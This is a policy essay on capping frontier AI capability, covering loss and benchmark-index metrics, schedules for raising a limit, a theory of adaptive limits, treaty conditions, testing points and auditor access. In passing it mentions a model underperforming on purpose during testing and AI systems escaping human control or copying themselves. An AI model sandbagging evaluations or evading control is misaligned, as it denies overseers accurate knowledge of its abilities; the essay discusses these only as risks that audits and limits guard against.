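During pretraining, a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. At 60%, it would be 0.51.

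The common limits that Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) are a form of adaptive limit. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. Models will not reach a perfect score soon, and measuring loss requires only the model and some text it has not seen. Unlike a compute cap, loss also reflects gains from better algorithms. For that reason, Tenobrus, who works at METR, considers it much better than compute alone, though possibly not the right metric for pacing (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.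 A regulator could therefore get a warning before the company finishes the model.

The main weakness of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 already showed. Loss and the ECI can also give different rates of AI improvement. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, using the company's measurements of loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, but the ECI shows no such change.

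One explanation for the fast decline is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. In that case, the decline should slow when the backlog is gone. METR researchers have suggested that the index didn't move in step because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's note, stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

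Limits based on the two measures would have affected OpenAI very differently. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a government had allowed each measure to improve only at its existing trend. At its new pace, OpenAI would have used up seven years of allowed improvement in loss in one year. A limit on the ECI that rose by 14 points a year would barely have affected the company. Until researchers can explain the difference, loss is more useful as a warning that something has changed than as the basis for deciding whether a company may use a model.

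### Tests of particular abilities

A general score can hide the abilities that a government worries about most. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, so a limit of 165 would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable. But Epoch AI also scores particular fields separately, and Fable scored higher in software engineering, which is closer to the work of building AI, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra's overall lead came partly from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. A highly specialised model could stay under the limit even more easily, because its general score may be low although it is very capable in its own field.

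One solution is to limit dangerous abilities directly. Epoch AI already has a cybersecurity version of the index, which includes many tests that the general index leaves out. On that version, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones. A government could set a ceiling on this score and similar ceilings for biology or AI research.

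Narrower tests track danger better but provide less data. Epoch AI will calculate a score for a field from as few as two suitable benchmarks. The testing company Vals AI has a benchmark for autonomous AI research with only five tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model came first with 35.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 32.1%. With so few tasks, one good or bad result could reverse the order. Running the test on Fable 5.1 also cost $1,481, so repeating it many times to reduce the noise would be expensive.

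A law could require a model to stay below a general limit and several narrow ones. This would make it harder for a dangerous specialized model to pass. It would also make it more likely that a compliant model fails because of measurement error, so the narrow limits would need wider margins than the general one.

None of these scores directly measures what a model can do in a workplace. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work, including that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that companies sometimes train models for the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)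 found that two newer models, which top the ECI, still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model could therefore exceed a capability limit well before it could replace the researchers whose work the limit is meant to slow.

### What exactly the auditors test

The same model can score very differently depending on how people use it, so a law has to specify the test conditions as well as the maximum score.

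A capability limit must first specify whether it applies to the bare model or to the product that customers receive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers could count each blocked task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure the model alone, and others measured the whole product. Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI reported that Fable 5.1 still often refused tasks related to biology and hacking, which are among the abilities a limit should cover. Auditors ought to test the model without filters, because someone who stole it could remove them and the company's own researchers might work without them.

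A model's score also depends on its tools, because a model that can run programs and search the web will solve problems it would fail with text alone. Auditors should provide at least the tools that the company's own staff use, or the score will understate what the model can do inside the company.

The law would also need to set a budget per task for testing. Most leading models have adjustable effort settings, and a higher setting lets the model reason for longer at greater cost. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score at their highest settings, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. If auditors had allowed $4 per task, Fable would have had to run at a lower setting and would probably have scored worse. Without a fixed budget, a company could also submit a model for testing at a cheap setting and use a more expensive setting for its research. Scores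 will still change under a fixed budget, because running costs fall and the same money then buys more computation.

Finally, many copies of a model can work together. Model A from the earlier example has a capability of 160 and solves 12% of the hard benchmark. Suppose ten copies try each problem, and a program checks the answers and keeps any correct one. If their attempts were independent, the team would solve 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%, which corresponds to a capability of about 175. That gain equals about a year of progress at the current rate, without any new training. Real copies tend to fail on the same problems, so their gain would be smaller. Under a limit of 165, a single copy would be legal but a team at 175 would not, so the law would need to specify which to test.

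## Setting the limit and how fast it rises

The limit should start at or slightly above the score of the best existing model. The best public models scored about 166 in late October 2026. A limit of 160 would have forced companies to withdraw products that people were already using, and a fixed limit of 180 would have restricted nobody for about a year. But companies also have stronger unreleased models, so auditors would have to test those before lawmakers chose the number.

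Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about when to start strict pacing. They are confident that it makes sense by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting now would be clearly good, and others think it would make little difference. Starting early would mostly add time before that point, but it would also give regulators practice. A government that plans to wait might change its mind, or might not recognise that point until models have passed more dangerous milestones.

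### Four schedules

| Schedule | Who sets the next level | On what evidence | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Lawmakers or treaty members | Whatever persuades them to reopen the law | The limit stays where it is |
| Set annual increase | Lawmakers, once, at the start | Forecasts from the time of the law | The limit keeps rising |
| Steps after review | An agency, before each step | Tests and incidents at the current level | The limit stays where it is |
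| Adaptive limit | An agency, ideally under published rules | All new evidence about dangers and safeguards | The law has to name a default |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a fixed ceiling on compute, rather than capability, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring from 10^22. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that models would keep improving under such a cap. A fixed ceiling on capability would also stop that improvement.

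The ceiling can be well above today's models. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, countries let AI advance until the mid-2030s and pause only when it outperforms top human experts. The AI Futures Project thinks a constant ceiling on the models used for AI research would be feasible for a country acting alone only if the ceiling were fairly high. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

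If the law sets a fixed annual increase, lawmakers debate the rate only once. The limit then rises each year unless they pass another law, even if the agency loses its budget or a serious accident happens.

With reviewed steps, by contrast, progress stops until the agency acts. The closest existing proposal is the MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Senate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as requiring companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. Officials would judge each model separately under the bill, whereas under a stepped limit they would approve a level, such as 170, and any company could then build up to it.

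The main argument for raising the limit in steps is that it would restore pauses that used to happen naturally. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that there used to be gaps between new models because humans work slowly. Researchers used the gaps to probe each model and design better tests, and everyone else had time to strengthen their defences. Hammond expects the gaps to disappear once AI does the research, and wants companies and governments to create artificial ones.

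Under an adaptive limit, the size and timing of each increase depend on evidence. The limit might rise by ten points one year and not at all the next. The AI Futures Project would treat its risk ceiling similarly, reciprocating if China adopted comparable rules and relaxing the ceiling if China accelerated. An adaptive limit makes the most use of new information but also gives the agency the most discretion.

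### How much time a rising limit buys

Suppose the frontier would gain g index points a year without a limit, the law allows r points a year, and some worrying milestone is M points above today's best model. Without the limit, developers reach the milestone after M/g years. With it, they need M/r years. If the limit starts at the level of today's best model and r is smaller than g, then

delay = M/r − M/g = M(1/r − 1/g)

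On the ECI's recent trend, g is about 14 points a year. At that rate, developers would reach a milestone 21 points away, about the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in a year and a half. Under a limit that rises by 7 points a year, they would reach it in three years, a delay of a year and a half.

| Points allowed per year (r) | Years to gain 21 points | Delay if g = 14 | Delay if g = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
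| 14 | 1.5 | none | 0.75 years |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.6 years | 1.35 years |
| 7 | 3.0 | 1.5 years | 2.25 years |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.7 years | 3.45 years |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.5 years | 6.25 years |

Small differences in r matter much more when r is low. Lowering r from 14 to 10 points a year adds about seven months of delay, while lowering it from 5 to 3 adds almost three years. The starting level also affects the delay. With r at 7, each point of room above today's best model brings the milestone forward by about seven weeks. If lawmakers started the limit five points above the frontier as a concession to industry, the delay would shrink from 18 months to about nine.

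The second column of the table doesn't depend on g. As long as the limit holds, developers reach the milestone after M/r years, however fast they could have gone. If progress would have sped up, the delay is M/r minus the time developers would have needed without the limit. For example, suppose they would gain 14 points in the first year and then, with AI doing most of the research, 56 points a year. They would need about 13 months without a limit, so a limit that rises 7 points a year would delay the milestone by almost two years.

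A limit can also rise faster than today's trend and still matter later. For example, r = 28 would fit the mild slowdown that Dean Ball has in mind, and it would have no effect while the frontier gained 14 points a year. But Hammond expects that after full automation, models could improve every day by at least as much as they did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol is almost 8 points above GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, so at that rate developers would gain 21 points in under three days. Under a limit that rises 28 points a year, the same gain would take nine months.

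This only works if unused allowance expires. After two years of progress at 14 points a year, a limit that had risen by 28 points a year would be 28 points above the best model. At Hammond's pace, developers could use up that gap in less than four days. A law could prevent this by measuring each month's increase from the best model that auditors have tested. The limit would then stay close to the frontier while progress was slow, and would restrict developers as soon as progress accelerated.

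Measurement error also uses up part of the allowance. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval extends about three points above its estimated score, so to be confident that such a model complied, auditors would have to require an estimate about three points below the limit. This margin delays developers by five months if the limit rises 7 points a year, or by a whole year if it rises 3. The delay occurs only once if the margin stays the same, but if a shortage of hard benchmarks widened the margin from three points to five over a year, a limit that rose by 7 points would allow only 5 points of measured progress.

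Auditors could instead forbid a model only if the bottom of its interval is above the limit. Developers would gain about three points, and the milestone would arrive about ten months earlier than under the stricter rule. When lawmakers choose r, they therefore have to decide whether uncertainty about a score should count for or against the developer. In Epoch AI's data, the four models that set new records between February and June 2026 each raised the top score by 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the margin is about as large as the improvements auditors would have to judge.

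### A theory of adaptive limits

Most arguments for one schedule over another are informal. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo give a mathematical argument for making the limit depend on evidence.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale it up, through development or deployment, and can never scale it back down. Higher levels bring society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad.

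There are two ways to learn which is true. Learning by doing means scaling up and observing the results, which could do irreversible damage. Learning by waiting means staying at the same level and learning more over time, which postpones any benefits of scaling up. The two can interact, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. An unrestricted race relies mostly on learning by doing, while a fixed ceiling that developers have already reached leaves only learning by waiting.

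The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, for example because it might keep much of the profit while others suffer much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what private information the firm has or exactly how much risk it would accept. The regulator can tax the firm in any way that depends on the technology's path so far, or forbid it to take the technology above some level.

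Koh and Sanguanmoo define an adaptive speed limit as a series of caps, one for each period, that never go down. Each cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then, including what it learns as the firm scales up within the period. If ℓ is the firm's chosen level and ℓ̄ is the cap, then in each period t

penalty = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ ℓ̄ₜ, and infinite if ℓₜ > ℓ̄ₜ

The regulator sets the caps at the levels it would scale up to if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It works out a level for each possible piece of news by weighing expected benefits against expected harms, discounting later benefits somewhat.

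Koh and Sanguanmoo prove (Theorem 1) that the speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee. They judge each policy by its result in the least favourable case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the risk-loving preferences it might have. In one possible case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can't do better than controlling the technology directly. So no policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. They then show that the speed limit never does worse than direct control.

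The reason is that when a reckless firm chooses to stop, society would want it to stop too. Suppose the next step brings society 10 units of benefit if the technology is good and 10 units of harm if it is bad. Society should take the step if the chance of a good outcome is above 50%, but a firm that feels only half the harm would go ahead at anything above 33%. If the firm estimates the chance at 25% from its private evidence, it stops by itself, as society would want. At 40%, it wants to continue although society would expect to lose, so the cap has to hold it back. The full proof also covers firms that slow down because they might learn something important later. Waiting preserves their option to avoid a harmful step, and society values that option at least as much as they do.

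The guarantee means that the cap can block a step that society should want. Suppose the regulator's evidence suggests a 45% chance that the technology is good, but the firm has better evidence and correctly puts the chance at 70%. The cap still stops the firm. The regulator accepts this because it can't rule out that the firm is simply reckless.

Some policies look good in advance but give the regulator a reason to change them later, and a firm that expects this may behave differently to influence the change. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. By Theorem 2, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee.

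In their proof, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any policy with the same guarantee must impose the same caps and let the firm reach them without a net penalty. Such a policy could still differ by rewarding the firm for moving towards the caps, but these rewards encourage a firm with bad news to continue when it would otherwise have stopped. The regulator would eventually want to remove them, leaving only the speed limit.

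Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider that people may make a technology safer over time. In this version of their model, a bad technology turns into a good one at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already at a large scale. This gives waiting a second benefit, and both theorems still hold.

### How far the theory carries over

The theorems support adjusting the limit in response to evidence, not raising it by 7 points every year regardless. In the model, a preset schedule would be best only if nothing the regulator could learn would change its plans. If a serious incident in the second year would make the regulator want to stop raising the limit, a preset schedule gives a worse guarantee.

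The advantage of an adaptive limit over a preset one therefore depends on how much the regulator can learn. If companies disclose little and incidents stay secret, the regulator's caps will hardly differ from a schedule fixed in advance.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for frontier AI. The model has only one firm, but a company whose rivals might overtake it may continue despite bad news, so its behaviour below the cap no longer shows that continuing is safe. The model also assumes that the regulator can always enforce the cap and sees the level of technology exactly, whereas index scores can be wrong by several points.

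The model's account of danger is also too simple. In the model, a technology is either good at every level or bad at every level, but AI could be very useful at 165 and dangerous at 190. A regulator might then see years of good results and still know little about the next ten points. A company can scale back in some ways, such as by withdrawing a model, but it can't take back stolen copies or published methods.

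The theorems don't give a number either. To calculate the caps, a regulator would need to know what each level is worth to society and how likely each kind of evidence would be in a safe world and in a dangerous one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them, and they suggest that AI may still be some distance from needing any limit. Their work is a good reason to let evidence change the schedule, but it doesn't show whether the schedule should start at 5 points a year or 15.

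### When to loosen or end the limit

Whoever sets an adaptive limit needs to decide what evidence would justify going faster. Finke examined this question for a treaty in which NATO countries and China cap training compute. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, for raising the cap, from termination conditions, for ending the treaty.

Existing treaties are not much of a model. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its goal would count as achieved and the treaty should end. They mainly describe how a dissatisfied country can leave. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is especially relevant because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. Some members broke it or evaded its spirit, and Japan eventually gave notice that it would leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no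 end date, but the United States left it in 2002.

Finke judged possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they reflect the real level of risk, leave countries enough control over their own affairs, are easy to verify, and have succeeded in earlier agreements. It is hard to find a condition that is both accurate and easy to verify. A fixed period, such as five years, is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with safety, and companies that expect the limit to end can prepare to race ahead. Progress in safety research and in society's defences is a much better guide to risk, but experts disagree about how to measure it.

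In one experiment that Finke discusses, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the challenge was open to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator that had relied on the smaller test would have raised the limit too soon.

A long period without accidents is also weak evidence that a higher limit would be safe, because it mostly reflects models already in use, and the next level may bring new dangers. People with a stake in the decision could manipulate the record. Finke worries that someone might cause incidents to keep a limit in place, and companies that wanted a higher limit would have a reason to hide incidents.

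Finke recommends applying the cap immediately and giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the member countries couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. The plan is modelled on the ozone agreements, in which countries first promised to do research and adopted binding limits two years later. But Finke wants restrictions from the start because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion.

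A country could leave early, with four months' notice, if an extraordinary event threatened it. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outside country began building one. Finke would omit this right if no outside country could catch up.

Finke also suggests that a limit on capability might not need relaxation conditions. For example, a ban on AI that can copy itself and survive without human help targets the danger directly, so there may never be a reason to lift it. A limit on a general index does need such conditions, because a score of 180 isn't dangerous in itself, and a model at that level might become safe to use once researchers had better ways to control it.

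Because of the risk of an overhang, a regulator should loosen a limit gradually. If r is 7, the regulator could raise it to 10 and then to 14, checking at each stage that nothing has gone wrong, before removing the limit.

### Predictability for developers, flexibility for the regulator

Developers have good reason to want a preset schedule. A company may plan a training run months ahead and commit to a data centre even earlier. Finke cites 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for the largest centres. If the company knows the limit will be 173 next year, it can decide how much to build and spend the rest of its budget on making its models cheaper or safer. A preset schedule also leaves less room for lobbying and for officials to favour one company over another.

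A fixed schedule is less predictable than it seems, because a government would probably change it after a serious accident, even if it were set in law. Countries have similarly left treaties that no longer suited them. The change would come suddenly and without agreed rules. Developers might be better off knowing in advance which events would slow the schedule and by how much.

As a compromise, the limit could rise by 5 points a year by default and by 10 if developers met published safety conditions. The agency could freeze it for six months after certain kinds of incident, and would have to give public reasons for extending the freeze. Without a freeze, developers would reach a milestone 21 points away in 2.1 to 4.2 years. They could plan around that range and would share an interest in meeting the conditions. The agency could announce faster increases well in advance, since only slowing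 down is likely to be urgent.

The default matters most when the agency is weak or politically paralysed. If it is zero, an understaffed office could halt the whole industry by failing to finish its reviews, and lawmakers would soon face pressure to repeal the limit. If it is 10, developers would get the fast schedule without meeting its conditions. A low but positive default seems best, because a regulator can allow more the next year but may be unable to undo the harm from having allowed too much.

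## When to test a model and what happens if it exceeds the limit

A model's score keeps changing as the developer trains it, uses it internally, releases it and upgrades it. Auditors could apply a capability limit at any of these stages, but each choice would leave something unchecked.

| Point of testing | What auditors examine | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compute budget, new methods, scores from smaller runs | Plans that would clearly exceed the limit | Surprises from new methods or larger scale |
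| During training | Loss and benchmark scores at checkpoints | Progress faster than the forecast | Abilities that appear only after later training |
| First internal use | The model with the company's own tools | Models that could speed up AI research in secret | Abilities that emerge over weeks of use |
| Public release | The product and the model behind it | Products over the limit | Models that the company keeps for itself |
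| Later upgrades | New versions, tools and effort settings | Gains since the last test | Changes that outsiders make |

### From training plan to later upgrades

Checking a model before training costs the least, because the developer has spent little and can still change the plan. Companies already screen planned training runs to decide which models need safety testing, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Some let models below a compute threshold skip the full assessment. Above the threshold, researchers look for signs of a large jump in capability, such as a major new algorithm. A regulator could ask for the same information, along with a forecast of the model's benchmark score.

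During training, auditors can compare each checkpoint's score with the forecast. A sudden jump would justify more thorough tests, as would a surprisingly low score, which could mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose. Early checkpoints are hard to judge because a model may do badly on a benchmark until the developer has trained it to follow instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Auditors could test the model against a capability limit at the same points.

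If the limit is meant to slow automated AI research, the most important time to test a model is at its first internal use. Suppose the limit is 170 and applies only at release. A company could build a model that scores 180, have it design the next generation, and sell customers a weaker model that scores 169. The company would comply with the law while its internal progress continued at full speed, and someone could still steal the stronger model.

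A capability limit would require testing a model before staff use it, and company policies are weakest on this point. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. For models that reach its AI research thresholds, Google also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but staff can use the model in the meantime.

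Even that test would miss some things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, despite earlier testing by the company. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access. These were failures of behaviour, but long use could also reveal unexpected abilities.

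After a model is released, it is hard to decide which upgrades require a new test. Google checks new versions for material gains in capability after each round of further training. It repeats the full assessment only if the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. A capability limit would need a rule that leaves less to the developer's judgment, such as a full retest whenever a quick test shows a gain of one point, and at least every three months.

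How often auditors can test a model depends on the kind of test. Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's takes days, according to the Frontier Model Forum, because most of the work is automatic. A limit on a general index would rely on this method, so auditors could test many checkpoints. Testing for a specific skill an attacker would need, such as laboratory work, can take up to a couple of weeks. The most realistic method is to simulate an attack, for example by having novices attempt safe versions of the steps with and without the model. The Forum considers this too demanding to repeat for every model, so a limit on dangerous biological skills would probably rely on less demanding tests most of the time. Frequent testing of any kind also requires staff that auditors may lack.

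### Forecasts and headroom

A developer can often estimate a model's score from smaller training runs. Suppose models trained with the same methods on 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the planned compute score 146, 154 and 162. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, so the full run should reach about 170. If the limit will be 168 when training ends, the developer can plan a smaller run or stop early.

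Such forecasts can fail when larger models respond differently to a method. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that extra computation when answering did little for earlier models, which is partly why reasoning models didn't appear sooner. The gain that later models got from it might not have shown up in small runs. Forecasts are useful for planning, but auditors still have to test the resulting model.

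The developer also needs headroom, a gap between the model's score and the limit that covers measurement error and gains after the test. If the error is 3 points and the developer expects 2 points of later gains, it should aim for a score of 167 under a limit of 172. If the limit rises by 7 points a year, those 5 points equal more than eight months of permitted progress, so developers will want to keep headroom small.

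Later gains can be large, however. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Users can also build better tools around a model or train it further for one task. Some users have restricted data that testers never see, and Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. No practical amount of headroom would cover every such case. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what a user with given resources could achieve in a given time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding a buffer, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both.

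Google's policy comes closest to a headroom rule among current policies. It sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach a critical level between assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. For a company whose models gain 14 index points a year and are tested every three months, the same logic would put the alert 3.5 points below the limit. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, but sets no numerical margin.

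In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve company policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies hedged their commitments to major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its current policy makes delay depend partly on what competitors do, a condition that would matter less under a limit that bound every developer.

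### Responses to a model over the limit

When a model scores above the limit, the first response should usually be another test, but the developer must not be able to repeat the test until the model passes. Suppose a model's true score is one point above the limit and the test has a standard error of two points. The model has a 31% chance of scoring below the limit on a single test, and a 67% chance of doing so at least once in three independent tests. Auditors should therefore combine all the results and choose their methods in advance. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers write down their methods before testing, although testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it.

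While the auditors retest, the developer should stop training the model and lock its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. It could, for example, encrypt the weights and split the key with the auditors, so that neither could run the model alone. Pausing training is practical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

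One reason was that an upcoming model, Astra, seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Under a capability limit set at that level, the company would have had to keep Astra locked instead of going ahead with stronger safeguards.

If further tests confirm that a model is over the limit, the regulator could still permit restricted use. Approved researchers might study the model in isolation to learn what dangers the next level would bring, which would provide the evidence needed to adjust the limit. This would mean running a forbidden model, so it makes sense only if the isolation is good enough.

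Deletion is harder to justify under a rising limit, because a model 3 points over could become legal within months. Auditors would also struggle to prove that no copy remained. Deletion makes the most sense if a model is too dangerous to store or is so far above the limit that the developer would have to guard it for years.

Fines are better suited to misconduct than to a high score. A developer can exceed the limit by accident, because its forecast was wrong or the model improved faster than expected between tests. A harsh penalty for this gives the developer a reason not to test carefully. Suppose a model worth $2 billion is over the limit, and the law requires its deletion if anyone finds out. A thorough test would reveal the excess and cost the developer the full $2 billion. If a careless test leaves auditors a 25% chance of finding out, the expected cost is only $500 million.

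The incentive reverses if honest reporting leads to a delay that costs $200 million, while concealment, if caught, leads to deletion and a $1 billion fine. Concealment then has an expected cost of $750 million. A developer is better off reporting honestly when that costs less than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely change this calculation.

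If there were no penalty for overshooting, developers might build models far above the limit and store them until the limit rose. To discourage this, auditors could compare each result with the forecast the developer filed before training. After a first miss of a point or two, the developer would only have to lock the model. After a large or repeated miss, it would also have to aim further below the limit in its next run.

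### Open-weight and specialist models

Locking a model works only while the developer controls every copy. Once a company publishes the weights, the model can't be recalled, and anyone can improve it. A model might score 168 at release under a limit of 170, then reach 173 after other people add better tools and training. The developer would have obeyed the rule, and the people who broke it might be anonymous or abroad.

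Outsiders can substantially improve a small open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, which matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using extra computation per answer in a new way. Auditors should therefore train an open-weight model further and give it good tools before they score it. They should also require a larger margin below the limit than for a model that the company can withdraw.

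A rising limit reduces the problem over time. If outsiders raise a model's score by 5 points in a year and the limit rises by 7, the model stays legal unless the gains come before the limit has risen enough to cover them. They often do, since people tend to find better ways to use a model soon after its release.

A general limit would miss some specialist models, such as those for designing proteins, and these models may also fall below the compute threshold for testing. The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception to such thresholds for models with specialised capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. A law should make the same exception and require these models to be tested against a limit for their own field.

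The regulator must then decide whether exceeding one narrow limit makes a model entirely illegal. Astra was at OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, but customers also wanted it for mathematics and writing. The developer could try to remove the dangerous skill through further training and then resubmit the model. If the developer only blocked hacking requests, the model would still have the underlying ability, and the regulator would turn the limit into a capability trigger by accepting that fix.

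This may be a reasonable compromise for biology, where a specialist model could help approved laboratories develop medicines. It makes less sense for AI research, because the approved users would be the same companies that the limit is supposed to slow. Narrow limits also work less well when people combine models. One model might be good at ideas and another at carrying them out, so auditors who test each separately could miss what they can do together.

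### A checkpoint within the margin of error

In an example with invented dates and scores, a developer's smaller training runs pointed to a score of 170. The limit rises steadily by 7 points a year and will reach 172 on July 1, 2027. Auditors permit a model's use only if the top of the 90% interval for its score is at or below the limit.

| Date | Score (90% interval) | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
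| March 1 | Forecast of 170 (166–174) | 169.7 | Training starts, since the limit should be 172 by the time it ends |
| June 1 | 167 (164–170) | 171.4 | The first checkpoint passes, and staff may use it |
| July 1 | 171 (168–174) | 172.0 | The second checkpoint is too close to call, so the developer stops training and locks it |
| July 15 | 171.5 (170–173) | 172.3 | Longer tests narrow the interval, but its top is still over the limit |
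| August 22 | Unchanged | 173.0 | The developer may use the second checkpoint and sell access to it |
| December 4 | Unchanged | 175.0 | The developer may publish the weights, with 2 points of headroom for outsiders' improvements |

The developer is delayed by just over seven weeks, from July 1 to August 22, but its staff can keep working with the June checkpoint during that time. Without the longer tests, it would have had to wait until mid-October, when the limit reaches 174. Two weeks of testing saved about seven weeks, even though the estimated score went up by half a point. When uncertainty counts against developers, they have a reason to help auditors measure accurately.

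If the longer tests had instead given a score of 177, with an interval of 175.5 to 178.5, the model would have been clearly over the limit, and the developer would have had to keep it locked until June 2028. The developer would probably have done better to return to the June checkpoint and train it for less time.

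## What auditors need: access, staff, time and independence

To enforce a capability limit, auditors have to establish three things, and they could miss a breach if any one is missing. First, they must have seen every covered model, because the developer might have a stronger one that it never presented. Second, the model they tested must be the one in use, because the developer might change it after the test. Third, the score must reflect real elicitation effort, because auditors might have too little time or computing power to bring out the model's best performance.

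### What auditors have to establish

Finding every model is the hardest part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers keep many models at once, including checkpoints, internal research models, previews for partners and versions trained for a single customer. Some of these may run in the customer's own data centre. Testing a developer's flagship product reveals little about its other models.

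Auditors can use compute records to detect an undisclosed model, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much of the company's chip capacity the records cover. For example, a hypothetical company might have a million chips, and a frontier training run might use 100,000 of them for three months, or 25,000 chip-years. If auditors could account for 95% of a year's computing, the remaining 50,000 chip-years could hide two such runs, but at 99% the remaining 10,000 would be too few for even half a run.

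Brundage and colleagues would add random checks of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting hidden activity. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as auditors in other industries do. Under a capability limit, this could mean treating a model that auditors weren't allowed to examine as over the limit.
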